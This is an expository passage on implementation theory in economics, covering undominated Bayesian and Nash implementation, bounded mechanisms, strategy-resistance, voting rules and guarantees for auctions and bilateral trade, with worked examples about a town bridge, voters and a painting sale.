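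But it is also an equilibrium for all three residents always to deny valuing the bridge, because one resident can't get it built alone by admitting that she values it. The bridge is never built in this equilibrium. Excluding weakly dominated strategies doesn't rule this equilibrium out, because denying isn't weakly dominated for a resident who values the bridge. If both of the others admitted valuing it, she would get 10 by denying and 6 by admitting.

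### The theorem

Palfrey and Srivastava proved that the principal can solve such problems by adding messages to the direct mechanism. Their theorem has five main assumptions:

- There are at least three agents.
- Values are private.
- No type is indifferent among all the outcomes.
- Every type has a best outcome and a worst outcome.
- Any two types of the same agent rank some pair of outcomes differently.

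They also assume, mainly to simplify the notation, that no type can rule out any combination of the others' types. Under these conditions, every incentive-compatible allocation rule is the unique undominated Bayesian equilibrium outcome of some mechanism. Incentive compatibility is also necessary, by the revelation principle. A principal who can rely on agents to avoid weakly dominated strategies can therefore fully implement every rule she could partially implement.

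The fourth assumption holds whenever there are finitely many outcomes. Palfrey and Srivastava call the fifth "value distinction". Two types that differ only in how much they dislike risk may rank all certain outcomes the same way, so the principal may need to include lotteries among the outcomes. The published proof covers the case where each type strictly prefers a different member of the pair.

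### Four-part messages

Each agent's message has four parts. The first is a report of her own type. The second is another report, of either one of her own types or a type of some other agent. The third is a number from 0 up to, but not including, n + 2, where n is the number of agents. The fourth is the outcome she requests.

The principal normally applies the allocation rule x to the first reports and ignores everything else. But if all the agents but one use their second reports to name the same type for the remaining agent, that agent becomes the "target", and the outcome depends on the type they named, the numbers, and the target's own message.

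For any two types r and s of the target, let y₁(r, s) and y₂(r, s) be outcomes such that r prefers y₁ to y₂ and s prefers y₂ to y₁. The table shows the outcome when agent i is the target and her first report is r. The "top range" is [n + 1, n + 2), and agent i's "own range" is [i, i + 1).

| Others' numbers | Type they name | Target's second report is r and her number is 0 | Target's second report is another of her own types, s | Any other message from the target |
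|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the top range | r | Target's request | Target's request | Request with the highest number |
| All in the top range | s | y₁(r, s) | y₂(r, s) | Request with the highest number |
| All in the top range | a third type, u | y₁(r, u) | Target's request | Request with the highest number |
| All in the target's own range | r | Target's request | Target's request | Worst outcome for r |
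| All in the target's own range | not r | Worst outcome for the named type | Worst outcome for the named type | Worst outcome for the named type |
| Any other combination | any | Request with the highest number | Request with the highest number | Request with the highest number |

The last column covers a target who names r twice but sends a positive number, and a target who uses her second report to name another agent's type.

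### Why only the truth remains

The first step of the proof is to find each type's undominated messages. Requesting anything but one's best outcome is weakly dominated, because a request's only possible effect is that the principal grants it. We can therefore assume in the rest of the proof that everyone requests their best outcome.

Positive numbers are dominated too. If an agent sends 2.6, she can send 2.8 instead, which is halfway to the next whole number. The change matters only when the principal grants the request with the highest number, so it can't hurt her. It helps her if, for example, the highest rival number is 2.7 and comes with a request for her worst outcome. She has to stay below 3 because the whole-number part may matter when she helps make someone else the target. But there is no largest number below 3, so 2.8 is dominated by 2.9, which is dominated by 2.95, and so on. Economists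 have objected to such endless chains of messages.

The remaining messages have the number 0. If the two reports in such a message differ, it is dominated by the same message with the number 1/2. The principal treats 0 differently from a positive number only when the agent reports the same type twice, so an agent who reports two different types loses nothing by raising her number.

The only remaining messages name the same type twice. Consider an agent of type t who names another type, r, both times. She does better to keep r as her first report, change the second to t, and send the number 1/2. The first report hasn't changed, so the outcome is the same whenever the principal simply applies x. When the agent is the target, there are four possibilities:

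- If the others name t in the top range, the outcome changes from y₁(r, t) to y₂(r, t), which she prefers.
- If they name a third type in the top range, she gets her best outcome instead of y₁.
- If they name r in the top range, or any type in her own range, nothing changes.
- If their numbers form any other combination, her higher number can only help.

The new message therefore weakly dominates the consistent lie. As the bridge example shows, an agent might expect to gain from lying about her type in the first report, so the principal can't rely on truth-telling to dominate the lie. Palfrey and Srivastava therefore compare two messages that contain the same lie. The comparison works for every allocation rule, because x gives the same outcome for both messages.

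An agent's truthful message names her type t twice, with the number 0 and a request for the best outcome. No other message dominates it. If the others name t with numbers in her own range, the truthful message gets her best outcome. She would instead get her worst outcome if she changed her first report, raised her number while still naming t twice, or named another agent's type in her second report. The only other possibility is to name another of her own types, s, in her second report. If the others name s in the top range, this changes the outcome from y₁(t, s) to y₂(t, s), which is worse for her.

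These steps use most of the assumptions. Value distinction provides the pairs y₁ and y₂, and the best and worst outcomes provide the rewards and threats. The threats wouldn't influence a type that was indifferent among all outcomes. Private values ensure that an agent's ranking of these outcomes doesn't depend on what the others know.

It remains to show that the truthful messages form an equilibrium. Suppose there are at least three agents and all but one name their own type twice. The remaining agent can't make anyone a target, because targeting one of the others would require help from another agent. She can therefore affect the outcome only through her first report, and incentive compatibility ensures that she doesn't gain by lying there. With only two agents, a single agent could make the other a target.

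A type with several best outcomes may request any of them without changing the equilibrium outcome. Randomising doesn't change it either, because each type's undominated messages differ only in the request.

Incentive compatibility matters only in the last step. If the principal wanted the option that most of the three voters oppose, truthful messages would still be the only undominated ones. But voters would gain by lying in their first reports, so the mechanism would have no undominated equilibrium.

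One weakness is that a consistent lie is weakly dominated only because the liar would do worse if the other agents made the liar a target. Agents who avoid weakly dominated messages never do this, because they use both reports to name their own types. The proof therefore assumes that agents break ties based on a possibility that cautious opponents would never bring about.

### The three voters again

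In the voting example with private values, the top range runs from 4 to 5, and voter 1's own range from 1 to 2. The pair that distinguishes the types is a and b. When everyone always votes b, the corresponding message for a voter who prefers a is (t_b, t_b, 0, a). The voter reports the wrong type twice, sends 0 and requests a.

These messages are still a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, because no voter is ever a target and the other two voters' first reports are enough for b to win. But the message is weakly dominated for a voter who prefers a, as the table shows for voter 1.

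| What voters 2 and 3 do | Outcome if voter 1 sends (t_b, t_b, 0, a) | Outcome if she sends (t_b, tₐ, 1/2, a) |
|---|---|---|
| They don't both name the same type of voter 1 | Majority of first reports | Majority of first reports |
| Both name t_b, in the top range | a | a |
| Both name tₐ, in the top range | b | a |
| Both name t_b, in voter 1's own range | a | a |
| Both name tₐ, in voter 1's own range | b | b |
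| Both name the same type of voter 1, with other numbers | Request with the highest number; hers is 0 | Request with the highest number; hers is 1/2 |

The second message is never worse for her and is better in the third row, so the equilibrium in which b always wins uses a weakly dominated message. The second message is dominated by (t_b, tₐ, 3/4, a), which is also dominated. Her only undominated message is (tₐ, tₐ, 0, a).

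The residents need this mechanism, but the voters don't, because an untruthful vote is already weakly dominated on an ordinary ballot. Suppose each resident can be charged anything from 0 to 12, whether or not the bridge is built. For a resident who values the bridge, the best outcome is a free bridge and the worst is paying 12 and getting no bridge. The two types of resident also disagree about whether paying 5 for a bridge is better than paying nothing and having no bridge.

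A resident who values the bridge but denies it in both reports could instead keep the denial in her first report, admit the truth in the second, and send 1/2. If both neighbours name her true type in the top range, she gets a bridge for 5 instead of no bridge, a gain of 5. In all other cases she is at least as well off as before. Denying it twice is therefore weakly dominated, and in the only undominated equilibrium outcome the bridge is built whenever at least two residents value it.

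The principal still has to know that her rule is incentive compatible, which depends on the prior. If each resident valued the bridge with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, a resident who valued it would expect 6 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.32 = 5.12 from admitting it and 10 × 0.64 = 6.4 from denying it, so the rule would no longer be incentive compatible. The general mechanism can't fix this, because it only eliminates unwanted equilibria of a rule that is already incentive compatible.

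Choi and Kim (1999), in *A Nonparametric, Efficient Public Good Decision Mechanism*, apply undominated Bayesian implementation to public goods, such as a bridge that everyone can use. Their mechanism is designed to be efficient and nonparametric. The rules of a nonparametric mechanism don't depend on the probabilities of the agents' types, which is useful for a town that has no reliable estimate of how many residents value a bridge.

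### Types with the same preferences

Value distinction excludes types that differ only in what they know about others. For example, the principal may want the decision to depend on whether a resident has seen a survey of her neighbours. The survey changes her beliefs about them but not how much she values the bridge.

Under private values, whether a message is weakly dominated for a type depends only on that type's preferences. So a message that is undominated for a resident who has seen the survey is also undominated for a resident with the same preferences who hasn't seen it. Excluding weakly dominated strategies therefore can't stop either type from imitating the other. The principal would have to make the imitation unprofitable in some other way, as Bayesian monotonicity requires.

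### When preferences depend on others' types

Private values are the most restrictive assumption. Palfrey and Srivastava note that it fails, for example, when firms have different private estimates of the demand they all face.

Their third theorem gives a necessary condition for unique implementation that also covers such cases. The rule must be incentive compatible, and the principal must have a way to eliminate every deception that would change the outcome. One way, described by Bayesian monotonicity, is to offer a message that is worth sending only when the others deceive. Another is to make the deception weakly dominated for some type t that imitates a type r, while keeping r's equilibrium message undominated for r.

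The second way requires two plans, each of which specifies an outcome for every combination of types that the other agents might act as. There are two versions:

- Type r strictly prefers the first plan when the others act as their true types. Type t finds the second plan at least as good however the others misrepresent themselves. Some further pair of plans must also give t a strict reason to abandon the deception.
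- Type r is indifferent between the two plans when the others act as their true types. Type t strictly prefers the second plan in that case, and finds it at least as good however the others misrepresent themselves.

Under private values, a single pair of outcomes that the two types rank differently is enough, because t's preference between y₁ and y₂ doesn't depend on the others' types or on what they pretend to be. With interdependent values, t might prefer y₂ only when the others have certain types, and they could misrepresent their types so that the principal offers y₂ only when t doesn't prefer it. Palfrey and Srivastava consider these requirements so strong that they are unlikely to hold in most applications. They suggest that, beyond private values, excluding weakly dominated strategies may add little to what a principal can achieve in ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium.

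Their example is the version of the vote in which all three voters want whichever option most of their types favour. Each voter has type t_b with probability 0.8. Choosing the option that most types favour gives every voter a utility of 1 in every case, so their interests never conflict. Yet no mechanism can make this the unique undominated Bayesian equilibrium outcome. On an ordinary ballot, a voter of type tₐ can have a reason to vote b, and every other mechanism has the same problem.

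The four-part mechanism fails because the other two voters can base their messages on what they know. Suppose that voters 2 and 3 name tₐ in the top range only when they have type t_b, and otherwise send their usual messages. They then make voter 1 a target only when both have type t_b. In that case, if voter 1 has type tₐ but claims twice to have type t_b, the outcome is b, which is right for everyone. The message that was supposed to dominate her lie changes the outcome to a, so the lie is no longer dominated.

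To see why no other mechanism works, take any mechanism with an undominated equilibrium that always gives the right option. Suppose that all three voters now send the messages they would send in this equilibrium as type t_b, whatever their true types, and let m be voter 3's message. If voter 3 has type tₐ, she believes with probability 0.64 that both others have type t_b, so she wants b. Sending m gives her b, so she has no reason to deviate. The same is true of the other voters, so this deception is also an equilibrium.

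Palfrey and Srivastava show that the deception is undominated by ruling out the possible patterns of outcomes one at a time. A shorter argument starts by supposing that another message, m′, weakly dominated m for voter 3 when she has type tₐ.

1. If the other two send the same messages whatever their types, voter 3 learns nothing from them and prefers b. So m′ can never make b less likely than m does, whatever messages they send.
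2. If they send the messages of type t_b, m already gives b for certain, so m′ must give b for certain too.
3. Now let voter 1 switch to some other message while voter 2's stays the same, and suppose that m′ then makes b more likely than m does. Voter 1 could send this other message only when she has type tₐ. Switching from m to m′ would then make b more likely only when voters 1 and 3 both have type tₐ and a is the right choice. This would make voter 3 worse off, so m′ could not dominate m.
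4. The outcome must therefore be the same for m and m′ whatever voter 1 sends. Repeating the argument for voter 2 shows that it is the same whatever either of them sends.

So m′ is never better than m and can't dominate it. The argument still holds if the principal uses lotteries between a and b. Occasionally following one randomly drawn ballot removes the bad equilibrium under private values, but not here, because a voter of type tₐ whose ballot alone decided the result would still think b was probably better.

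If b always wins, the voters get the wrong option with probability 0.104, so each has an expected utility of 0.896 instead of 1. Every type of every voter does better in the truthful equilibrium. A principal might therefore expect the voters to coordinate on it, especially if they can talk beforehand, but excluding weakly dominated strategies is not enough to justify that expectation.

### When agents know one another's preferences

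The theorem for private information grew out of an earlier result for settings where the agents know one another's preferences but the principal doesn't. Palfrey and Srivastava published the earlier result in *Nash Implementation Using Undominated Strategies* (1991), after the 1989 paper, but the result had circulated as a working paper since 1986. It uses undominated Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy. If there are at least three agents and none is ever indifferent among all outcomes, the principal can fully implement any rule that satisfies "no veto power". This condition requires the rule to accept an outcome whenever all the agents, or all but one, rank it first.

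Ordinary Nash equilibrium is much more restrictive. Eric Maskin showed that a rule can be implemented in Nash equilibrium only if it is monotonic. This means that an outcome the rule selects must still be selected after preferences change, unless some agent now prefers another outcome that she previously considered no better.

Plurality voting violates this condition. Suppose three voters rank the options a, b, c from best to worst, two rank them b, c, a, and two rank them c, b, a. Option a wins with three first places. If the last two voters move b above c, b wins with four first places. But those two voters still rank a last, so a has not fallen relative to any other option in anyone's ranking. Any messages that formed a Nash equilibrium with outcome a before the change still do, because no deviation has become profitable.

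Under undominated Nash equilibrium, a change in how two voters rank b and c is enough, even though neither option was the original winner. The principal can make these voters' old messages weakly dominated by adding unlikely cases in which they choose between b and c. Palfrey and Srivastava's examples of rules that satisfy their conditions include plurality rule, majority rule and the rule that accepts every Pareto-efficient outcome.

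A proof in Maskin and Sjöström's *Implementation Theory* (2002) shows how similar the two theorems are. In the proof's mechanism, each agent names an outcome and reports everyone's preferences, then reports her own preferences a second time and sends three whole numbers. If all the agents, or all but one, name the same outcome and report the same preferences for everyone, and the rule accepts that outcome for those preferences, the mechanism chooses it.

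Otherwise, the principal may use the numbers to select an agent and give her whichever of two outcomes she prefers according to one of her two reports about herself. Lying in the second report is dominated, because the principal uses it only to choose for her. If she lies in the first report, she can make the principal more likely to use the second by sending a larger number. She can always send a larger number, so a message is undominated only if both reports are truthful.

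The main difference is that agents with complete information can contradict each other's lies. With at least three agents, the principal can disregard a single dissenting report, so the rule doesn't need to be incentive compatible, but it must be when each agent alone knows her type, because nobody can contradict her. However, the 1989 theorem doesn't require the rule to satisfy no veto power.

Excluding weakly dominated strategies makes a particularly large difference when a rule must select a single outcome. Maskin and Sjöström report a theorem for such rules when there are finitely many options, at least three of them can be the outcome, and agents may have any strict ranking of the options. A principal can fully implement such a rule in Nash equilibrium only if it always follows one particular agent's preferences. In undominated Nash equilibrium with at least three agents, she can implement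 any such rule that satisfies no veto power, including plurality voting with a fixed way of breaking ties.

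## Bounded mechanisms and predictions without equilibrium

The general mechanism of Palfrey and Srivastava relies on infinite chains of messages, each dominated by the next. In the bridge example, a resident who values the bridge can deny this in her first report, admit it in her second and send the number 1/2, but 3/4 would be better, 7/8 better still, and so on. The truthful message dominates none of these, because denying it in her first report gets her a free bridge when both neighbours admit valuing the bridge.

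Suppose every resident who values the bridge stops at 3/4. Then every first report is a denial, so the bridge is never built, and no resident can get it built by changing only her own message. This is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with a bad outcome, and the theorem excludes it only because each resident could have sent a slightly higher number.

Jackson (1992) objected to such "tail-chasing" constructions in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*. The paper shows that if a principal may use any mechanism and preferences satisfy a basic condition, she can implement every allocation rule in undominated strategies, whether or not it is incentive compatible. A result this strong suggests that something is wrong with the mechanisms.

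### A mechanism that always gives an agent the worse outcome

*Implementation in Undominated Strategies via Bounded Mechanisms* (Sen, 2021) reproduces Jackson's example, which has two agents and two options, a and b. Agent 1 may prefer either option, and agent 2 always prefers a. The principal wants agent 1 to get whichever option she likes less. In a direct mechanism, lying would be a dominant strategy for both of agent 1's types.

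In Jackson's mechanism, agent 1 can send X, Y, or any message from the infinite sequences X₁, X₂, … and Y₁, Y₂, …. Agent 2 can send S or any message from the infinite sequences F₁, F₂, … and G₁, G₂, ….

| Agent 1's message | Agent 2 sends S | Agent 2 sends Fⱼ | Agent 2 sends Gⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | b | a | a |
| Xₖ | b | a if j ≥ k, otherwise b | b |
| Y | a | b | b |
| Yₖ | a | a | a if j ≤ k, otherwise b |

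Suppose agent 1 prefers a. X dominates every Xₖ, because it gives a in more cases. Y₁ dominates Y, and each Yₖ₊₁ dominates Yₖ, so every message in this infinite sequence is dominated. None of them dominates X, because each Yₖ gives b against Gₖ₊₁, where X gives a. X is therefore her only undominated message.

If she prefers b, the same reasoning leaves only Y undominated. Y dominates every Yₖ, and X and all the Xₖ form an endless chain of dominated strategies. No Xₖ dominates Y, because against Fₖ, Xₖ gives a and Y gives b.

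Agent 2's only undominated message is S, which is the only one that gives a when agent 1 sends Y. Each Fⱼ is dominated by the next, and F₁ dominates every Gⱼ. So when agent 1 prefers a, the agents send X and S and the outcome is b. When she prefers b, they send Y and S and the outcome is a.

Agent 1 has no good reason to accept this. If she prefers a and expects agent 2 to send S, any message in that list, such as Y₁ or Y₁₀₀₀, gives her what she wants. The solution concept rules out Y₁₀₀₀ because Y₁₀₀₁ is slightly better, and the same reasoning rules out every other message she would sensibly choose.

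Palfrey and Srivastava's theorem also requires an equilibrium, so it can't be abused in quite the same way. Jackson's example has no undominated equilibrium, because X is not a best response to S. But Palfrey and Srivastava's mechanism removes unwanted equilibria the same way Jackson's removes Y₁₀₀₀.

### Bounded mechanisms and strategy-resistance

Jackson proposed that the principal should use only bounded mechanisms, in which an agent can replace any weakly dominated message with an undominated message that weakly dominates it. Every finite mechanism is bounded. Starting from a dominated message, one can move to a message that dominates it and repeat this as long as the new message is also dominated. These moves never return to an earlier message, and there are finitely many messages, so they must end at an undominated one.

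This requirement brings back incentive constraints. Suppose a bounded mechanism implements a rule F, possibly set-valued, in undominated strategies. This means that the outcomes that can arise when every agent sends an undominated message are exactly those that F allows. Assume private values, and fix the types t₋ᵢ of all agents except i.

1. Take any outcome a that F accepts when agent i has type r. Some undominated messages produce it. Call agent i's message m.
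2. Now let agent i have type t instead. If m is undominated for t as well, F must also accept a at (t, t₋ᵢ).
3. If m is dominated for t, boundedness supplies an undominated message m′ that dominates it. With the others' messages unchanged, m′ produces some outcome b. Type t likes b at least as much as a, and F must accept b at (t, t₋ᵢ).

Either way, for every outcome that F accepts when agent i has type r, there is an outcome that F accepts when i has type t and that type t likes at least as much. Jackson called this condition strategy-resistance. If F accepts only one outcome for each profile of types, the condition reduces to strategy-proofness, meaning that type t likes the outcome for t at least as much as the outcome for r, whatever types the others have.

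Majority rule passes this test, and the ordinary ballot implements it. The bridge rule fails because, when both neighbours value the bridge, a resident who also values it gets 6 from the outcome the rule picks for her true type and 10 from the outcome it picks for the other type. No bounded mechanism can therefore implement the bridge rule in undominated strategies.

### Bounded mechanisms with equilibrium

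The derivation assumed that every combination of undominated messages must give an acceptable outcome. If the principal also expects agents to play an equilibrium, only the equilibria in undominated messages must give acceptable outcomes, and bounded mechanisms can implement much more. *Undominated Nash Implementation in Bounded Mechanisms* (Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava, 1994) gives conditions for implementation in undominated Nash equilibrium by bounded mechanisms when agents know one another's preferences. Virtually all economic environments satisfy these conditions.

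In an invented example, a buyer values a painting at 10 or 4, and the seller, who has no use for it, knows which. The principal wants the painting to sell for 8 if the buyer's value is 10 and for 3 if it is 4. This rule is not strategy-proof, because the buyer always wants to be thought to have the lower value. The principal asks both the buyer and the seller to report the buyer's value, but the seller may request a test instead.

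| | Seller says 10 | Seller says 4 | Seller asks for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer says 10 | Sale at 8 | Sale at 3, seller fined 20 | Sale at 7, seller fined 100 |
| Buyer says 4 | Sale at 8, seller fined 20 | Sale at 3 | No sale, seller fined 100 |

The buyer's answer affects her own payoff only if the seller asks for a test. In that case, she wants to buy at 7 if her value is 10 but not if it is 4, so a false answer is weakly dominated. The seller avoids the fines by giving the same answer as the buyer. In the only undominated equilibrium, both tell the truth and nobody pays a fine. Ordinary Nash equilibrium also allows both to say 4 when the value is 10.

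Two rounds of deletion give the same result here, since the seller's best response is clear once the buyer's lies are deleted. For economic settings, Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava likewise give a simple mechanism whose undominated equilibrium outcomes are those that survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies.

This addresses the objection well when people know one another's preferences, but it does not repair the theorem for private information, because a seller who doesn't know the buyer's value cannot match her answer.

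### Undominated strategies without equilibrium

Undominated equilibrium requires players to avoid weakly dominated strategies and to anticipate correctly how the others will play. A weaker prediction, which drops the second requirement, is that each agent sends some undominated message, but the principal doesn't know which. Under private values, the agents then need to know only their own preferences, and the principal needs to know nothing about their beliefs.

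The two predictions differ in the sale of the painting. If the buyer's value is 10, she says 10. But the seller's answer of 4 is also undominated, because it would be the best answer if the buyer said 4. A seller who wrongly expects her to lie and say 4 therefore sells at 3 and pays the fine.

They also differ in the direct mechanism for the bridge. Residents report without knowing one another's values, and each values the bridge with probability 0.5. There are two undominated Bayesian equilibria without randomisation: either every resident who values the bridge admits that she does, or everyone always denies it. So in equilibrium, if all three value the bridge, they either pay 4 each or get no bridge. If we don't assume equilibrium, two of them might admit it and pay 6 each, while the third denies it and gets the bridge for free. These are not equilibrium strategies, because if the third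 resident correctly expected her neighbours to be truthful, she would get 3.5 on average from admitting and 2.5 from denying.

A principal who relies on this prediction must usually accept several outcomes for the same types, so it is natural to study set-valued rules. If she uses a bounded mechanism to implement a single-valued rule, she gains nothing over dominant strategies.

### Compromises in voting

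Few useful voting rules can be implemented in dominant strategies when there are three or more options. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, applies to rules that choose a single winner, allow voters to have any ranking, and let at least three options win. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always picks the same voter's favourite.

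Börgers (1991), in *Undominated strategies and coordination in normalform games*, showed that there is always a procedure without a dictator that guarantees Pareto-efficient decisions when voters merely avoid weakly dominated strategies. A decision is Pareto-efficient if no other option would be better for some voter and worse for none.

In a simple mechanism that Sen describes, each of n voters announces a ranking and a whole number from 1 to n. The principal divides the sum of the numbers by n and takes the remainder r. The option at the top of voter r + 1's ranking wins. If three voters announce 1, 3 and 2, the sum is 6, the remainder is 0, and voter 1's favourite wins.

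For each voter, naming a false favourite is weakly dominated by naming the true one with the same number, because the favourite she names matters only when she is picked. No number is dominated, because each gets her picked for some announcements by the others. The winner is therefore always some voter's favourite, which guarantees efficiency when rankings are strict.

But this game can never choose a compromise, which is an efficient option that is nobody's favourite. If one voter ranks the options a, c, b from best to worst and another ranks them b, c, a, both might accept c. Sen explains that a mechanism seems to need messages that get a voter her true favourite in order to make lies dominated, but such a message may also dominate the one that leads to the compromise.

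Börgers found that, with three options, a variant of approval voting accepts exactly the efficient outcomes, including compromises. Ordinary approval voting, in which each voter approves as many options as she likes and the most approved option wins, suggests why a fourth option causes problems. With three options, an undominated ballot approves only the voter's favourite or her top two. So if everyone prefers x to y, anyone who approves y also approves x, and y can at most tie with x. With four options, a voter who ranks them w, x, y, z may approve only w and y, withholding approval from x to help w and approving y to keep out z. Suppose two voters have this ranking and cast this ballot, while a third ranks the options z, x, y, w and approves only z and y. Then y wins with three approvals, although all three voters prefer x.

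Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019) solved the open problem of implementing the full set of efficient outcomes for any number of options in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*. They extended the game with whole numbers. As Sen describes the idea, voters have "blue" messages that lead to their favourites and "green" messages that lead to compromises. In some situations a green message does strictly better than a blue one, so blue does not dominate green. The mechanism achieves this without ever choosing an inefficient option.

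How much the principal gains depends on what she wants. In *A Complexity Result for Undominated-Strategy Implementation*, Carroll (2014) prefers a weaker definition of implementation, in which every outcome must be acceptable but some acceptable outcomes may never occur, because a principal who can't predict which undominated messages agents will send can't count on any particular acceptable outcome anyway. By that standard, a dictatorship already implements the efficient set. The 2019 result makes compromises possible but doesn't ensure them. Börgers also proved that with only two voters or three options, no bounded mechanism can implement an efficient rule that, for some profile of rankings, accepts only compromises.

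### Which set-valued rules are possible

Strategy-resistance is necessary for this kind of implementation but not sufficient. Sen reports that Shinji Ohseto showed in 1994 that the plurality rule, which selects every option that the most voters rank first, is strategy-resistant but not generally implementable in this way.

One reason is that strategy-resistance concerns a single change of type by a single agent. The message that replaces a dominated one must do at least as well against everything the other agents might send, and it must also lead to acceptable outcomes. It may then be dominated for a third type and need replacing too, while the other agents' messages change similarly.

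Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*, express this as a condition on tables of outcomes. With two agents, a suitable table must exist for any infinite sequence of rankings for each agent and any outcome the rule accepts when both have their first ranking. The table has that outcome in its top-left corner, and the rule must accept the entry in row r and column c when agent 1 has her rth ranking and agent 2 has his cth. Moving down one row must never make the outcome worse under agent 1's new ranking, and moving right one column must never make it worse under agent 2's.

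They prove that a strong form of this condition is necessary and sufficient if agents are partially honest. A partially honest agent cares about the outcome first, but if two messages lead to the same outcome, she prefers the one that misstates her ranking fewer times. Without that assumption, a complete description of the implementable rules has been hard to find.

### Adding outcomes to a strategy-proof rule

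A practical approach is to start from a strategy-proof rule and add outcomes that the principal likes better. Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024), in *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design, public good provision*, give sufficient conditions for a finite mechanism to implement the enlarged rule. Besides strategy-resistance, there are two requirements:

- For each agent, the rule that always picks her favourite among the accepted outcomes must be strategy-proof.
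- For any two types of an agent, there must be two outcomes that they rank differently and that no other agent likes better than their favourite accepted outcome. If the principal can charge money, she can usually ensure this by attaching large payments for the other agents.

The bridge fits these conditions well. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a standard strategy-proof method for such decisions, builds the bridge if the residents' combined value exceeds its cost of 12. It then charges each resident the amount, if any, by which the cost exceeds the other residents' combined value. If exactly two residents value the bridge at 10, each pays 12 − 10 = 2, and the principal has a deficit of 8. If all three do, nobody pays, because any two residents' values already exceed the cost, and the deficit is 12.

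Mukherjee and colleagues add a second acceptable outcome, in which residents also cover the deficit in proportion to their remaining gains. Two residents then pay 6 each, or three pay 4 each, the equal split the principal originally wanted. A finite mechanism can therefore get the bridge built exactly when at least two residents value it, with either the VCG payments or the equal split. The principal doesn't need to know the prior or expect an equilibrium, but she can't be sure of breaking even.

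The same method applies to auctions. The enlarged rule allows either the result of a second-price auction with a reserve price or a sale to the highest bidder at her full value. If the two highest values are 10 and 6 and the reserve is 5, the seller receives 6 or 10.

The method applies to matching men with women when only the men's preferences are private. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single and no man and woman prefer each other to their partners. Choosing the stable matching that is best for the men is strategy-proof for them, but it gives every woman her worst partner among all stable matchings. A finite mechanism can implement the rule that accepts every stable matching, which allows better outcomes for women.

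### Ranking mechanisms without beliefs

Whether these enlarged rules are improvements depends on how the principal compares sets of outcomes. Börgers and Smith (2012), in *Robustly Ranking Mechanisms*, propose a method that uses only the elimination of weakly dominated strategies. In Sen's account, one set-valued rule outperforms another if, for every profile of types, the principal likes each outcome of the first at least as much as every outcome of the second, and likes some outcome strictly better.

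Börgers and Smith found mechanisms that rank above dominant-strategy ones both in voting and in trade between one buyer and one seller. A small change to a posted price shows how this can happen. At a price of 50, trade takes place if the seller's cost is below 50 and the buyer's value is above it. In the modified mechanism, the seller may lower the price to 40, and the buyer states which of the two prices he would accept. Answering honestly is a dominant strategy for him. A seller with a cost of 30 may reasonably choose either price, since 50 earns her more if the buyer accepts, but he is more likely to accept 40. Every trade that would have happened at 50 still happens, because a buyer who accepts 50 also accepts 40, and some trades with buyers whose values lie between 40 and 50 may happen too.

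The seller in this example must think about the buyer's likely value and assume that he will answer sensibly, but she need not consider what he believes about her. *Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) calls a mechanism strategically simple if such first-order beliefs are enough to choose a strategy. All dominant-strategy mechanisms are strategically simple, but so are many others, which can be more flexible in both trade and voting.

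The later paper *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) allows voting rules to use lotteries. If voters may have any preferences, the only dominant-strategy rules are random dictatorships, which draw a voter with fixed probabilities and choose that voter's favourite. The principal can do better for the voters with rules under which their best votes depend on their beliefs, even if she knows nothing about those beliefs.

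### What a principal can guarantee

Yamashita (2015), in *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, measures a mechanism by the expected payoff it guarantees a cautious principal when agents play undominated strategies. For each profile of types, the principal assumes that agents will send whichever undominated messages are worst for her. She then averages her payoff over her own prior, which the agents need not share.

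Searching all mechanisms for the best guarantee looks hopeless, so Yamashita first finds an upper limit. Take any finite auction in which bidders can opt out. A bidder whose value is close to 0 has an undominated message that is at least as good for her as opting out, whatever the others do. A bidder with a slightly higher value has an undominated message that is at least as good for her as that one, and so on up the scale. If each bidder's value exceeds the previous one's by d, copying the previous bidder's message would earn her d more whenever it wins. Her profit must therefore rise by at least d times the probability of winning with that message. Adding up the small steps gives

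vᵢqᵢ(v) − pᵢ(v) ≥ ∫₀^{vᵢ} qᵢ(z, v₋ᵢ) dz,

where qᵢ(v) is bidder i's probability of winning when the values are v, and pᵢ(v) is what she pays. The principal can't rule these messages out, since they are undominated, so her guarantee can't exceed the best average result that satisfies this inequality.

With private values, a second-price auction with a suitable reserve price attains the limit under three conditions. The principal's prior must have a positive density everywhere, and it must treat the bidders symmetrically. For a seller who wants revenue, the third condition is that each bidder's "virtual value" rises with her own value and does not rise with anyone else's. A bidder with value v has virtual value v − (1 − Φ(v))/φ(v), where Φ(v) is the probability, given the others' values, that her value is at most v, and φ is the corresponding density. For two bidders with independent values,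 uniform between 0 and 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1. The best reserve is 0.5, where the virtual value is zero, and the guaranteed revenue is 5/12, or about 0.42, compared with 0.33 without a reserve.

In trade between one buyer and one seller, a posted price gives the best guarantee of total gains if the gain from trade, multiplied by the joint probability density of the buyer's value and the seller's cost, rises with the value and falls with the cost. This condition holds when the value and cost are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A price of 0.5 then guarantees expected gains of 0.125, three quarters of the 0.167 from trading whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

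These results are compatible with the mechanisms that outperform posted prices and second-price auctions, because an extra option can raise the gains from trade without raising the guarantee. The seller who may lower her price to 40 might never do so, in which case the result is the same as with a fixed price of 50. Likewise, the enlarged auction rule may always produce the second-price result.

Interdependent values change the kind of mechanism that is optimal. Yamashita treats a bid as undominated if it is undominated for at least one of the item's possible values to the bidder. In a second-price auction, a bidder who knows only that an oil lease is worth between 1 and 2 to her may then bid anything in that range, but nothing outside it. In the earlier example, where an item is worth 2s + t to a bidder of type s whose rival has type t, the seller must allow for bids as low as 2s, whereas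 the bidder bids 3s in the efficient equilibrium. With independent uniform types and no reserve price, the seller's guaranteed revenue is 2/3, compared with 1 in equilibrium.

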